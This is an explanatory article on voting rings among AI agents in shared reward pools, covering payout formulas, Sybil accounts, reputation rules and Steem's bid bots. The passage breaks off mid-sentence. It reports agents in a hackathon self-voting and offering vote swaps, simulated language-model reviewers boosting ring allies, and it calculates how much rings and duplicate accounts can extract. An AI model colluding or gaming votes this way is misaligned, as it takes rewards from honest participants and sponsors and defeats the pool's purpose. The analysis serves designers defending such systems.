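# Voting Rings Among AI Agents and the Design of Shared Reward Pools

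## Shared reward pools, votes and voting rings

A shared reward pool is a fixed amount of money, points or places that an online system divides among its participants in each period, usually according to the votes they cast on one another's work. Because the amount is fixed, when one participant gets more, the others get less. People ran such pools long before AI, but in some of them the participants are now agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that post, vote or flag without a person approving each act.

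Token-paying social networks are the clearest example of a shared reward pool. On Steemit, posts compete for shares of a daily pool of the platform's own currency. Reputation systems for agents fit the term more loosely, since the reward is the business that a good score attracts. In peer review at large machine-learning conferences, the pool is the list of accepted papers, and *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers as competitors of the authors they judge. In matching funds, a sponsor divides a fixed sum among projects according to the donations each attracts from the public, so a donation also acts as a vote.

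### A weekly vote among 100 agents

Suppose 100 agents share a pool of 1,000 units every week. Each agent publishes one piece of work, reads what the others have published and casts one vote for another agent's piece. The payout rule is the formula that turns votes received into a share of the pool. This example uses the simplest rule, in which an agent's share is the number of votes it received, divided by the number of votes cast, times 1,000. When all 100 agents vote, each vote is worth 10 units, so an agent with seven votes earns 70 units and an agent with none earns nothing. The average is 10 units however the votes are distributed.

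Carvalho and Larson (2010), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, worked out the properties of this kind of rule. In their model *n* agents share a reward *V*, and each agent must hand out exactly *M* points among the others. The payout is

share of agent *i* = (*V* / *nM*) × (points that *i* received from the others).

With *V* = 1,000, *n* = 100 and *M* = 1, this gives the 10 units per vote in the example. The shares always add up to *V*, so the sponsor never overspends. An agent's own vote is not in the formula for its share, so no agent acting alone can raise its payout by voting dishonestly. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. A related term in the peer selection literature, "impartial", describes rules under which participants cannot influence whether they win.

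An impartial rule, under which an agent's vote cannot affect its own reward, protects against a lone cheat but gives the agent no reason to vote honestly. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that under such a rule a participant who cares only about winning a prize is indifferent between a truthful report and any other. Carvalho and Larson conclude that their rule is "extremely susceptible to collusions". In the weekly vote, a vote is worth nothing to the agent that holds it and 10 units to the agent that receives it, so agents can gain by trading votes.

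In Carvalho and Larson's formal account, collusion involves two parties, a liar and a beneficiary. The liar gives the beneficiary more than it thinks the work deserves, and the beneficiary pays the liar. With 10 units at stake, any payment above zero and below 10 leaves both better off. The payment can be a vote in return instead of money. Carvalho and Larson treat larger conspiracies as sets of such pairs.

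### Flags, stake and duplicate accounts

Most working systems add other mechanisms to simple voting. One is the flag, a negative vote or report that lowers a contribution's reward or visibility; some platforms call it a downvote. If a flag cancels one vote in the example, an agent with three votes falls from 30 units to about 20.2, because 99 votes now divide the pool, and each remaining vote gains about 0.1. The nearly 10 units the target loses are spread across all the other agents. Pools need flags to deal with spam and plagiarism, but agents can also file false ones. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for agents that report one another, and much of it addresses false flags.

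In stake-weighted voting, a vote counts in proportion to the tokens its holder has locked up. If one of the 100 agents locks up 101 tokens and the other 99 lock up one each, the large holder's vote moves 505 units and each of the others moves 5. Steemit uses a version of this system. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) reconstructed the formula from the platform's source code and found that a vote's force also depends on a limited budget of voting power and on a percentage that the voter picks.

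One reason to weight votes by stake is to deter Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as separate participants. In the example, someone who registers 20 of the 100 accounts has 20 votes and can direct 200 units a week. Under a stake-weighted rule, splitting the same tokens among 20 accounts adds no voting weight. The drawback is that wealthier holders have more influence, and a wealthy holder can still direct all its votes to its own account.

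A voting ring is a group of accounts, belonging to one party or many, that vote for each other by arrangement or habit, whatever the quality of what they vote on. Two excellent authors may vote for each other every week on the merits. Their votes would look reciprocal in the records, but they are not a ring, because they would stop if the work got worse.

### What trading does to the pool

Two agents whose work is unremarkable can expect few votes. If they agree to vote for each other, each is sure of 10 units a week and gives up nothing, since its own vote never earned it anything. The 20 units come from the agents that would otherwise have received those two votes. Every other agent can make the same calculation. As more of them trade votes, fewer uncommitted votes remain, and an honest agent earns less each week.

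If all 100 agents pair off, each receives exactly one vote and 10 units. The best author gets the same as an agent that published a blank page. The tally no longer shows which work was good, and agents no longer have a reason to produce good work if it takes any effort. The sponsor still pays out 1,000 units a week and gets nothing in return.

Vote trading only partly fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's selfish choice leaves everyone worse off. The agents as a group still collect the full 1,000 units, and they avoid the work. The losers are the good authors and whoever funds the pool, at least until the sponsor notices and closes it. A designer therefore should not count on participants to police trading out of common interest.

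Votes can also be uninformative when agents are not trading them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that paid no reward for participation. If a sponsor finds that votes do not track quality, the pool is failing, but a voting ring may not be the cause.

### Collusion, with and without an agreement

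Economists developed the idea of collusion for firms that ought to compete. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) defines explicit collusion as an agreement among competitors that relies on communication or transfers between them to suppress rivalry. Two agents collude explicitly in the weekly vote when they exchange messages promising each other their votes.

Tacit collusion needs no messages. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain that economists use the word "collusion" here only because the outcome may resemble that of a cartel. What holds the arrangement together is repetition and the expectation of retaliation. In their basic model two identical firms charge a high price and split a profit π in each period. A firm that undercuts its rival takes the whole of π once, after which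 a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping the high price is then worthwhile if

(π/2) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ π, which holds when δ ≥ 1/2.

With *n* firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.67 for three, so cartels get harder to sustain as they grow.

Vote traders can keep their agreements more easily than these firms can. An agent that breaks a swap and votes for a stranger earns nothing extra that week and loses its partner's vote from the next week on, so almost any concern for the future is enough to keep it loyal. The exception is an agent that promises its single vote to two partners and collects from both. It gains quickly, so a threat is needed to deter it.

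None of this shows that a ring will form. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory identifies which collusive outcomes could last but is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will reach one. Green and colleagues argue that firms can often keep an arrangement running without talking but will usually have to talk to start one. In the example, each agent has 99 possible partners and no obvious way to settle on one. But a habit of returning votes might be enough. If agent A votes for agent B on the merits and B votes back the following week, neither has a reason to stop.

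The distinction between starting collusion and running it also affects what an auditor can infer from logs. If the participants communicated only at the outset, economists would still call the arrangement explicit collusion, while lawyers, on Green and colleagues' reading, would probably call it a tacit agreement. So a message log that shows no coordination during the weeks of voting does not rule out a deal that the agents, or their owners, made earlier.

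### Why intent and agreement fit AI agents badly

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The definition does not require secrecy, lawbreaking or mutual agreement, and the report gives several reasons for leaving these out.

Intent is hard to ascribe to simpler systems, such as a trading algorithm that has merely settled on the most profitable strategy. Statutes written for people and firms may not cover what software does. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold either, since agents can communicate in ways very different from human ones. Agents' choices can also be correlated without communication. Two copies of one model, for example, may vote alike only because they read the same posts under the same instructions.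 Textbook cases of collusion involve rivals who overcome a temptation to compete, but Hammond and colleagues also count agents whose interests coincided from the start, if their cooperation is unwanted.

Other writers keep closer to the older usage. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cite a common definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms, for advantage at others' expense. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same conduct. Early in 2026 Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, held a programming contest in which agents submitted projects and voted on a $30,000 prize pool. Some agents advertised vote exchanges. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) acknowledges that the contest rules did not prevent this. Those agents were colluding, or at least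 offering to, if collusion means cooperation that defeats the purpose of the vote, but arguably not if it means breaking a written rule.

The broader sense of collusion is more useful to somebody who runs a pool, because the damage is the same whether or not a rule forbids it. In this sense, collusion is cooperation among agents that benefits them at the expense of others or against the purpose of the system. This definition requires somebody to say what the purpose is. Idowu and colleagues list the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion among the field's open problems, and a sponsor who has never written down what votes are supposed to reward will have trouble drawing that boundary.

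### One operator, instructed agents, or a habit nobody ordered

If accounts 14 to 18 always vote for one another in the weekly vote, at least three explanations fit the table of votes.

One operator may own all five accounts, in which case there is only one decision-maker and no real cooperation. There is fairly strong evidence that this happens among agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a protocol that lets clients rate AI agents in public registries on several blockchains. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it enforces this by comparing addresses,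 and an owner can open another address. Ownership records alone may not show who controls an agent. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum, but Xiong and colleagues attribute part of such concentration to platforms that register agents on their users' behalf.

Alternatively, the five agents may be separate decision-makers that somebody told to cooperate. Their owners might have copied the prompt containing that instruction from one another, or each might have written it independently. Li and colleagues tested agents instructed in this way by simulating a conference with 50 language-model agents. They placed ten of the agents in two rings of five and gave ring members the goal of maximising the whole ring's acceptances. Across two model families, members raised their allies' scores in at least 83% of the chances they had. This is good evidence that agents will keep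 a pact but no evidence that they would form one on their own, since the researchers supplied the ring, the goal and the option of boosting an ally.

The five agents may instead have started cooperating unprompted. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems can learn to collude even when their developers don't intend it, because colluding increases their reward. Their best-known example comes from German petrol stations, where price-setting algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Those were pricing programs, not language models casting votes, and researchers inferred the collusion from the margins. Agents built on the same model might also cooperate for another reason, which Hammond and colleagues discuss for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that expects its near-copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate without asking the other to do so.

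Circle's contest shows how hard it is to separate the explanations in practice. The company described the event in *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) as designed to run without human judges. After the event, it counted 1,851 votes and found that agents had voted for themselves and offered to trade votes, but it could not rule out that people had steered some of the accounts. An offer to swap votes reads the same whether a model wrote it unprompted, an owner requested it or a person typed it.

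The explanation matters because the remedies differ. Against a single operator, a pool can make accounts expensive or demand proof of separate ownership, but neither measure stops five agents that really are separate. If the agents acted on instructions, somebody can be held responsible, provided the sponsor can obtain the prompts. If they cooperated unprompted, there is nobody obvious to punish. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can redeploy a sanctioned agent with a trivial change and present it as a new one. In that case, the sponsor still controls the pool's rules, including who may vote on whom, how votes turn into money, and what a flag can do.

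## Working out what a ring can earn under a payout rule

How much a ring can take depends heavily on the payout rule, and a designer can work it out before a pool opens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the payout rule as a formula that turns everyone's votes into everyone's share.
2. Decide how honest agents vote.
3. Add a ring, and state how many members it has, where they send their votes and how many honest votes their posts attract.
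4. Compare the ring's take with what its members would have earned by voting honestly, and with what outsiders now earn.

The weekly vote, in which 100 agents cast one vote each over a pool of 1,000 units, will do as the test case. Ten agents form a ring and the other 90 vote honestly. Suppose the honest votes spread evenly over all 100 authors, so that each author, inside the ring or out, gets 90 / 100 = 0.9 of a vote. That is an average over many weeks, since nobody can cast nine-tenths of a vote. (Strictly, the ban on self-votes raises a ring member's average to 0.91, which is too little to matter.)

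### A ring of ten under the proportional rule

Under the proportional rule, an author's share of the pool equals its share of the votes. The ring's ten votes all go to its own members, who also receive 10 × 0.9 = 9 honest votes. The ring holds 19 of the 100 votes and collects 190 units, or 19 per member. The other 90 authors hold 90 × 0.9 = 81 votes and collect 810 units, or 9 each. If the ten had voted honestly too, everyone would have earned 10.

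For a ring of *k* members among *n* agents who share *V* units, each member's gain over honest voting is

(*V* / *n*) × (1 − *k*/*n*).

Each vote is worth *V*/*n*, and 1 − *k*/*n* is the fraction of that value that would otherwise have gone to outsiders. A member of a pair gains 9.8 units a week, a member of a ring of ten gains 9, and a member of a ring of fifty gains 5. Two agents can therefore get nearly the full benefit, and each added member slightly reduces what the others gain. A designer who uses this rule should expect pairs and small groups before large rings, which is a problem because small groups leave less evidence in the voting record.

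A ring can also earn units without receiving any honest votes. Suppose its members publish blank pages and all 90 honest votes go to outsiders. The ring still casts ten of the 100 votes for itself, so it receives a tenth of the pool, or 100 units. If its members had voted honestly, they would have earned nothing and each outsider would have earned 1,000 / 90, or about 11.1 units, instead of 10. Joining the ring is worth 10 units a week to an author of blank pages and 9 to an author of average work, so the worst authors have the most to gain.

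### When the payout curve bends upward

Some payout rules give popular posts more than a proportional share, so that the best work stands out. A simple one squares the votes. If *vᵢ* is the number of votes that agent *i* received, then

payout of agent *i* = *V* × *vᵢ*² / (*v₁*² + *v₂*² + … + *vₙ*²).

If the ring spreads its votes so that each member receives one, each member has 1.9 votes and scores 1.9² = 3.61. The ten together score 36.1. Each outsider scores 0.9² = 0.81, and the 90 of them score 72.9. The ring receives 36.1 / (36.1 + 72.9), or about 33.1%, of the pool, which is about 331 units.

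The ring does far better by putting all ten votes on one member's post. That post then has 10.9 votes and scores 118.81. The other nine members score 0.81 each, or 7.29 together, so the ring scores 126.1. The outsiders still score 72.9, so the ring takes 126.1 / 199 of the pool, about 634 units. This requires the favoured member to vote for itself. If the rules forbid self-voting, that member can vote for another member instead, and the ring takes about 597 units. If the ring posts blank pages that get no honest votes, its ten votes on one post still score 100 against the outsiders' 90, and it takes about 526 units.

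The money from a concentrated vote arrives in one account, so the members have to take turns or pay one another. This weakens the ring, since a member that has had its turn can leave. But the squared rule, unlike the proportional rule, also gives members a reason to recruit. If the members share the proceeds equally, each member of a pair that votes for one post earns about 47 units, and each member of a ring of seven earns about 65.

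These figures depend on the second step of the procedure much more than the proportional ones do. If each honest agent picks a post at random, some outsiders will get two or three votes by luck, and squaring magnifies their scores. The ring's average take then falls to roughly 230 units if it spreads its votes and 470 if it concentrates them. If the honest agents instead give ten votes to each of nine excellent posts, those posts score 900 in total, and a ring with no honest votes gets 11 units by spreading its votes or 100 by concentrating them. An upward-bending curve is therefore most dangerous where honest votes are few or scattered. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all comments on Moltbook received no upvotes, so ten coordinated votes there would have outweighed the votes on almost any other comment.

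*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies the same formulas as ways to divide a blockchain's reward among miners according to the computing power each contributes. Its comparison also applies to an author with four votes. Under the squared rule, one account with four votes scores 16, while four accounts with one vote each score 4 in total, so the author gains by merging accounts. Under a square-root rule, one account scores 2 and four accounts score 4 in total, so the author gains by splitting. Under the proportional rule, the author scores 4 either way.

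Chen and colleagues prove that, for participants who care only about their expected reward, the proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole pool, charges nobody, ignores names, and leaves no gain from splitting one contribution among several accounts or merging several into one. The rule is still vulnerable to voting rings, and a ring of ten collects 190 units under it. The proof doesn't address this because the miners in its model contribute computing power and do not vote on each other.

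Their analysis also applies to a sponsor considering awarding the pool by lottery. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single miner, whose chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. This gives miners who dislike risk a reason to combine their efforts. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule with the same basic properties can remove that reason while the reward stays uncertain. Paying every miner a definite fraction of the reward removes it.

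### What free accounts add

So far each agent has held one account. Suppose now that registration is free, that every account has one vote, and that each ring member opens nine more accounts. The ring can then cast 100 votes, while the honest agents can still cast 90. If the honest votes are spread over the original 100 authors as before, 9 of them go to the ring's posts. The ring then receives 109 of the 190 votes and takes about 574 units under the proportional rule, about three times the 190 it took before. If the new accounts also publish filler, and honest votes are spread evenly over all 190 accounts, the ring takes about 776 units.

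| Case | Ring's total | Per member, if shared equally | Per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional rule | 190 | 19 | 9 |
| Proportional rule, no honest votes for the ring | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Squared rule, ring's votes spread | 331 | 33.1 | 7.4 |
| Squared rule, ring's votes on one post | 634 | 63.4 | 4.1 |
| Proportional rule, nine extra accounts per member | 574 | 57.4 | 4.7 |

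An agent can form a ring without partners. With one account and a ban on self-votes, it can expect 0.99 votes from the other 99 agents, or about 10 units a week. If it opens a second account and the two vote for each other, it can expect 2.99 of the 101 votes, or about 30 units. The second account brings in about 20 units a week because it adds a vote and lets the agent's original vote go to itself.

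A flat weekly fee for each account would drive out most honest authors before it stopped the cheats. The fee would have to be about 20 units to deter a second account, and an honest agent with average work earns only 10. A one-time registration fee has the same problem, because over any period the second account earns twice as much as an honest one. Newcomers could not afford such a fee, though popular authors could.

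### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call the use of Sybil accounts a Sybil attack. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that computers on an open network cannot, in practice, establish that two accounts belong to different parties when no central authority vouches for them.

The only direct way to prove that two accounts have different owners is to give them a task that one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass such a test under ρ names. If an agent running on a laptop must be able to pass, an operator with 100 times the laptop's computing power can pass under 100 names. All accounts must also take the test at the same time, because otherwise a single machine can pass it under one name after another, without limit.

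Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If an account needs *q* members to vouch for it, an attacker that gets *q* accounts admitted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can create several identities by passing the tests of a different group of *q* members for each. For example, it can create nine identities if there are 90 honest members and each account needs ten members to vouch for it.

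A reward pool usually has a sponsor who can act as the missing authority, so Douceur's result does not rule out protecting it. But a sponsor that asks only for an email address or a cryptocurrency wallet leaves that job to whoever issues those, and many issuers will give one person as many as they want. Douceur warns that a system that relies on such implicit certification can lose its protection when somebody changes the underlying service for unrelated reasons.

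Douceur's paper opens with a line from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, who reports the claim that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy limit a person who runs ten accounts by hand, because they have to write ten sets of posts, remember which account holds which opinions, and log in to vote from each. An operator of AI agents can copy one agent's configuration and start it ten times, and the main extra cost is computing. Since one operator owns all the copies, the ring doesn't depend on trust between members or have to divide the proceeds.

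*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes the same conditions in open publishing networks, where identities are cheap, coalitions form easily and generative models have made plausible text nearly free. Prost argues that rate limits work only if identities cost something. The weekly vote is limited to one per account, but members of the ring with nine extra accounts each voted ten times as often as the limit was supposed to allow. Xiong and colleagues found very low prices for fabricated reputations, which suggests that such a limit may offer little protection.

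### Reputation rules that treat accounts alike

A sponsor that cannot verify accounts might try to discount the fake ones by giving more weight to accounts that others trust. A reputation rule gives each account a score based on the network of who trusts whom, or who voted for whom. The rule is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two accounts' labels swaps their scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule can withstand Sybil attacks.

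A rule is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use extra accounts to catch up with an account that ranked higher. Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) include a theorem that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof, even if the attacker can add only one account. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links pointing to them, is symmetric and so is not rank-sybilproof.

The reason is clearest when the attacker can add many accounts. Suppose a low-ranked agent registers 100 new accounts and has them vote for each other in exactly the pattern of the original 100. The two halves of the network are now identical, so a rule that depends only on the pattern must give the top author and its copy the same score, and the low-ranked agent owns the copy. A rule that gives everyone the same score would prevent the agent from gaining rank this way, but it would be useless. Under the proportional rule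 with one vote per account, the copied half would collect 500 of the 1,000 units.

The solution is to give up symmetry by choosing some accounts that the sponsor already trusts and measuring trust outward from them. Loiseau lists two rules of this kind. The max-flow rule scores each account by how much trust can flow to it along the links from a trusted account. No fake account can score higher than its owner did alone, though the owner may still improve its rank. PathRank, which is based on the shortest chain of trust from the trusted account, also prevents the owner from improving its rank. A fake account depends on its owner for trust, so it cannot be closer to the trusted account than its owner is.

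In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) object that these tests look at fake accounts one at a time. Under the max-flow rule, no fake account outscores its owner, but each can still have a respectable score, and an attacker can raise their combined score indefinitely by adding accounts. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total that an attacker's accounts gain with the honest work the attacker put in. This test is better for a reward pool because, if payouts follow reputation scores, 100 accounts with modest scores can collect more than a single account with a high one, so the sponsor has to limit what they can earn together.

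### Splitting stake across accounts

The agent copied the voting network without spending anything because every new account came with a vote. Under stake-weighted voting, the copies have no influence until the agent buys tokens for them, so it gains nothing by splitting its stake under a proportional payout rule. This does not contradict Cheng and Friedman, because their attacker can create links between its own accounts without spending anything.

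*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018), a security analysis of Steemit, suggests that weighting votes by coins can make Sybil attacks impossible. Weighting stops users from gaining voting power by opening extra accounts, but it doesn't prevent every use of those accounts. The paper lists extra accounts that vote only for their owner's posts as one way selfish users can promote their own work. In its simulations, once the number of selfish voters passed a threshold, a few more of them seriously damaged the ranking of posts.

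Stake weighting can also distort rankings when everyone is honest. Kiayias and colleagues prove that once users hold different amounts, Steemit's voting system cannot guarantee that the post with the most support across the community will come first, because wealthy holders may prefer a different one.

### When a ring earns more than self-voting

If a pool allows self-votes, agents with equal stakes gain nothing by forming a ring under the proportional rule. When each of the ten agents votes for its own post, it receives one vote from itself and 0.9 from honest agents, and earns 19 units, the same as in the ring. It also doesn't have to rely on partners who might betray it.

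In *Financial Incentives in Crowdsourced Content Curation*, Monteoliva Mosteiro (2018) estimated that, under July 2018 conditions, a Steemit user who cast ten full-strength votes a day on their own posts would have increased their token holdings by 19% in a year. The formula and inputs printed in the thesis give about 26%. The 19% figure would follow if the user kept only the three-quarters of each payout that goes to authors and none of the quarter reserved for voters. Self-voting was profitable in tokens at either rate, but Monteoliva Mosteiro points out that the token's price could fall if most users did it.

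Anyone can see self-voting, and large holders on Steemit may flag a self-voter's posts until they earn nothing. Monteoliva Mosteiro describes how a user can hide the practice by dividing their tokens among several accounts that vote for one another. The user earns no more than before, but the votes look ordinary. Splitting tokens this way also gets around a ban on self-votes. A ban therefore makes rings more attractive, both to separate agents and to one operator with several accounts, unless the sponsor can tell who owns each account.

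Caps on votes per target have a similar effect. Suppose each agent has ten votes a week and may give at most one to any author, itself included. An agent acting alone can give itself only one vote. Two agents can each keep two votes within the pair, and a ring of ten can keep all its votes. If the rules also forbid self-votes, the ring needs eleven members. A cap therefore raises the number of members a ring needs to keep all its votes, but an operator who can open eleven accounts can run such a ring alone.

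With an upward-bending payout curve, a ring can earn more than its members would by self-voting, even when the rules allow unlimited self-votes. Under the squared rule, ten agents that each vote for themselves take 331 units in total, the same as a ring that spreads its votes. If they all vote for one member's post, they take 634, so coordinating earns them about 303 more units a week. A single holder with ten times the stake could get about the same result by voting for its own post, so the ring gives small holders an advantage that a large holder already has.

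## Checking the calculation against Steem

The calculation for the weekly vote rests on guesses about how voters behave, which can be checked against Steem. Steem is a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Since 2016 it has divided newly created tokens among the authors and voters of Steemit and several smaller sites. It is probably the best-documented reward pool that bots have exploited on a large scale, because anyone can read every vote and payment. Most of these bots were scripts that followed fixed rules, so Steem is evidence about which behavior a pool rewards, not about what a language model would do.

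### From new tokens to a payout

Monteoliva Mosteiro worked out Steem's mid-2018 rules from the source code. Every three seconds, the chain added a block of transactions and created new STEEM tokens, at a rate of about 9% a year. Three-quarters of the new tokens went into the reward pool, 15% went to holders of locked tokens, and 10% went to the witnesses, the 21 elected operators who produced the blocks. Li and Palanisamy, in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, put the pool's income in August 2018 at about 53,800 STEEM a day.

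To vote with any weight, a user must lock up STEEM as Steem Power. Users cannot sell Steem Power, and if they withdraw the tokens, they receive them in 13 weekly instalments. But they can lend Steem Power to another account, which then votes with it.

Each account also has voting power, a percentage that falls with every vote and recovers over time. A full-strength vote uses about 2%, and an empty account refills in five days, so a user can cast about ten full-strength votes a day without running down. Users may vote more often, but each extra vote counts for less. A vote gives a post

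reward shares = Steem Power × voting power used.

The post collects reward shares for seven days, and then

payout = pool balance × (the post's reward shares / recent claims),

where recent claims are the reward shares of all posts over the past seven days. This is the proportional rule from the weekly vote, with stake in place of a head count. At the values Monteoliva Mosteiro measured in July 2018, a full-strength vote from someone with 10,000 Steem Power was worth 0.64 STEEM.

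The author received at least three-quarters of the payout. The rest was for the voters, as "curation rewards", and early voters got more of it than late ones. If a post had *b* reward shares before a vote, the vote added *r*, and the final total was *T*, that voter's part of the quarter was

(√(*b* + *r*) − √*b*) / √*T*.

When four users with equal stakes vote in turn, they get 50%, 21%, 16% and 13%. This formula rewards people for finding good posts early, but it also rewards bots for voting before anyone has read the post. Steem therefore reduced the reward for votes in the first 30 minutes. A user who voted after one minute kept a thirtieth of the reward, and the author got the rest. Li and Palanisamy found that voting weight peaked six seconds after publication and again three seconds after the half-hour penalty ended. Hardly anyone can open and judge a post in six seconds, so the first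 peak suggests that automatic voting was routine.

### The return on self-voting

Monteoliva Mosteiro's estimate that self-voting returned 19% a year assumes a user who publishes ten posts a day and gives each of them one full-strength vote. Each vote pays the user's Steem Power times *D*/50, where *D* combines the size of the pool, the recent claims and the total stake. In late July 2018 *D* was 0.0032. With 3,650 votes a year and all earnings locked up again, the stake grows by a factor of

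(1 + 0.0032/50)^3650 ≈ 1.26.

Under the rules that the thesis sets out, a user who is the only voter on their own post also collects the voters' quarter of the payout. If they wait half an hour to vote, they receive it as the voter, and if they vote earlier, the forfeited part comes back to them as the author. The thesis's lower figure fits a user who never receives that quarter, so 26% is the better estimate, provided that nobody flags the posts and *D* stays where it was. A later upgrade sent forfeited curation rewards back to the pool instead, though a self-voter could avoid that loss by waiting. A commenter in the thread *RE: HF21 Addition* recalls that the change was made because the old rule encouraged early self-voting.

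A return of 26% was possible, even though the pool received only 6.75% of the token supply a year (three-quarters of 9%), because most tokens were not voting at full strength. Some holders had not locked theirs up, and others voted rarely. If the pool pays out about as much as it takes in, *D* implies that the votes cast in July 2018 were equivalent to roughly 29% of all tokens voting at full strength. Each abstention raised the value of other holders' votes. If every holder had locked up everything and voted only for themselves, each would have earned 6.75%, less than the 9% by which new tokens were diluting their holdings.

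The return on self-voting depends on turnout. In the weekly vote, all 100 agents voted, and a ring of ten took 190 units. If half of the 90 honest agents had not voted, the ring would have received 14.5 of the 55 votes and taken about 264 units.

### Bots and the market for votes

The thesis sorts Steemit's voting bots into four kinds:

- Curation bots vote automatically for posts that are likely to become popular, judging by features such as keywords or pictures, and earn their owners curation rewards.
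- Delegation bots gather Steem Power on loan from large holders and vote for the posts of authors who pay.
- Bid bots, by far the most common, are delegation bots that run an auction. Between votes they take payments from any number of authors, then divide a full-strength vote among them in proportion to their bids.
- Moderation bots use Steem Power that users lend without expecting a return, and downvote posts they identify as unsuitable.

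Software also wrote some of the posts. *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes many accounts that published automatically to collect author rewards.

Selling votes paid about as well as self-voting and took less work. Suppose a bid bot's vote adds 100 STEEM to the payouts of the posts it supports. The authors get 75 of that, so they profit as a group if they bid less than 75 in total. If competition pushes the bids up to 75, the bot's owner collects 75 from the authors and about 25 in curation rewards. The owner would have made the same 100 by self-voting, but would have had to publish posts and would have shown up in the records as a self-voter. Someone who used the same stake to vote for strangers' posts on the merits would have earned about 25 on average.

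This is the arrangement Carvalho and Larson described, in which a beneficiary pays someone for a dishonest evaluation. The calculations for the weekly vote assumed that ring members had already found one another. On Steem this wasn't necessary, because an author could buy a vote from a stranger in one transaction. A posted price solved the problem of settling on a partner, and the two sides had to trust each other only for one sale.

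### How much of the pool the bots took

Three measurements show that bots were important by 2018, although each measures something different.

Between 1 July and 1 August 2018, eight of the ten accounts that earned the most in curation rewards were voting bots, according to Monteoliva Mosteiro. Since curation rewards depend on stake, this mainly shows that bots had a lot of Steem Power to vote with. The ranking doesn't include what they earned from bids.

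Li and Palanisamy searched Steem's blockchain records from March 2016 to August 2018 for vote sales. They treated a payment as suspicious if its memo field contained only a link to a recent post by the sender. Of 18.2 million payments, 27.7% met this test. In 2.9 million of these cases, or 16.2% of all payments, the recipient then voted for the post within seven days of its publication. One recipient made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million.

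The 16.2% is a share of the number of payments, not of their value or of the reward pool. The rule misses any sale in which the buyer paid outside the chain or wrote something else in the memo, but it would count a voter who accepted payments and turned down bad posts. A payment followed by the matching vote is still much stronger evidence than a pattern of votes alone, which might come from two people who like each other's work.

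A Steemit user, FireDream, measured the bots' share of the pool in *24 hrs analysis of Bid-Bot usage in Steemit* (2018). On 22 and 23 May 2018 a public tracker listed 99 bid bots. FireDream counted the votes of the 19 largest, which by his estimate accounted for 95% of the bots' voting value. In 24 hours they voted for 2,225 posts by 1,488 users and directed 11,302 STEEM to those posts, about 23% of what the pool received that day. Half of this went to 163 posts. Just over half of the buyers had less than 100 Steem Power, so many were small users who paid to be noticed, but this group received only about a quarter of the value.

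FireDream's figure covers one day and was not peer-reviewed, but the method is simple enough to trust for a rough estimate. The figure is a lower bound on the votes that had little to do with quality, since it excludes self-votes, private vote trading and the smaller bots. FireDream points out that some of the promoted posts may have been good.

Li and Palanisamy traced the suspected bots' voting strength to a network of large holders, who lent them Steem Power in return for regular payments. The biggest lender had earned more than $1.5 million. Weighting votes by stake had made Sybil accounts useless for gaining influence, but a bot without tokens of its own could rent Steem Power.

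### What voting did to the ranking

Steemit also used votes to decide which posts readers saw first, so a purchased vote affected a post's ranking as well as its payout. Kiayias and colleagues studied the ranking in a simplified model of the platform. Each player has a liking between 0 and 1 for every post, and the best post is the one with the highest total. Players vote in rounds. An honest player looks at the first few posts on the list and votes for the one it likes most, with a strength equal to its liking. The system succeeds if the final list ranks posts by total liking, whatever the players' likings are.

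Their theorem, which the previous section mentioned for unequal stakes, also covers the case in which everyone holds the same stake. The outcome then depends on whether voting power has time to recover. A full-strength vote takes 2,895 rounds of three seconds to regain, so *M* posts end up in the right order after *R* rounds if

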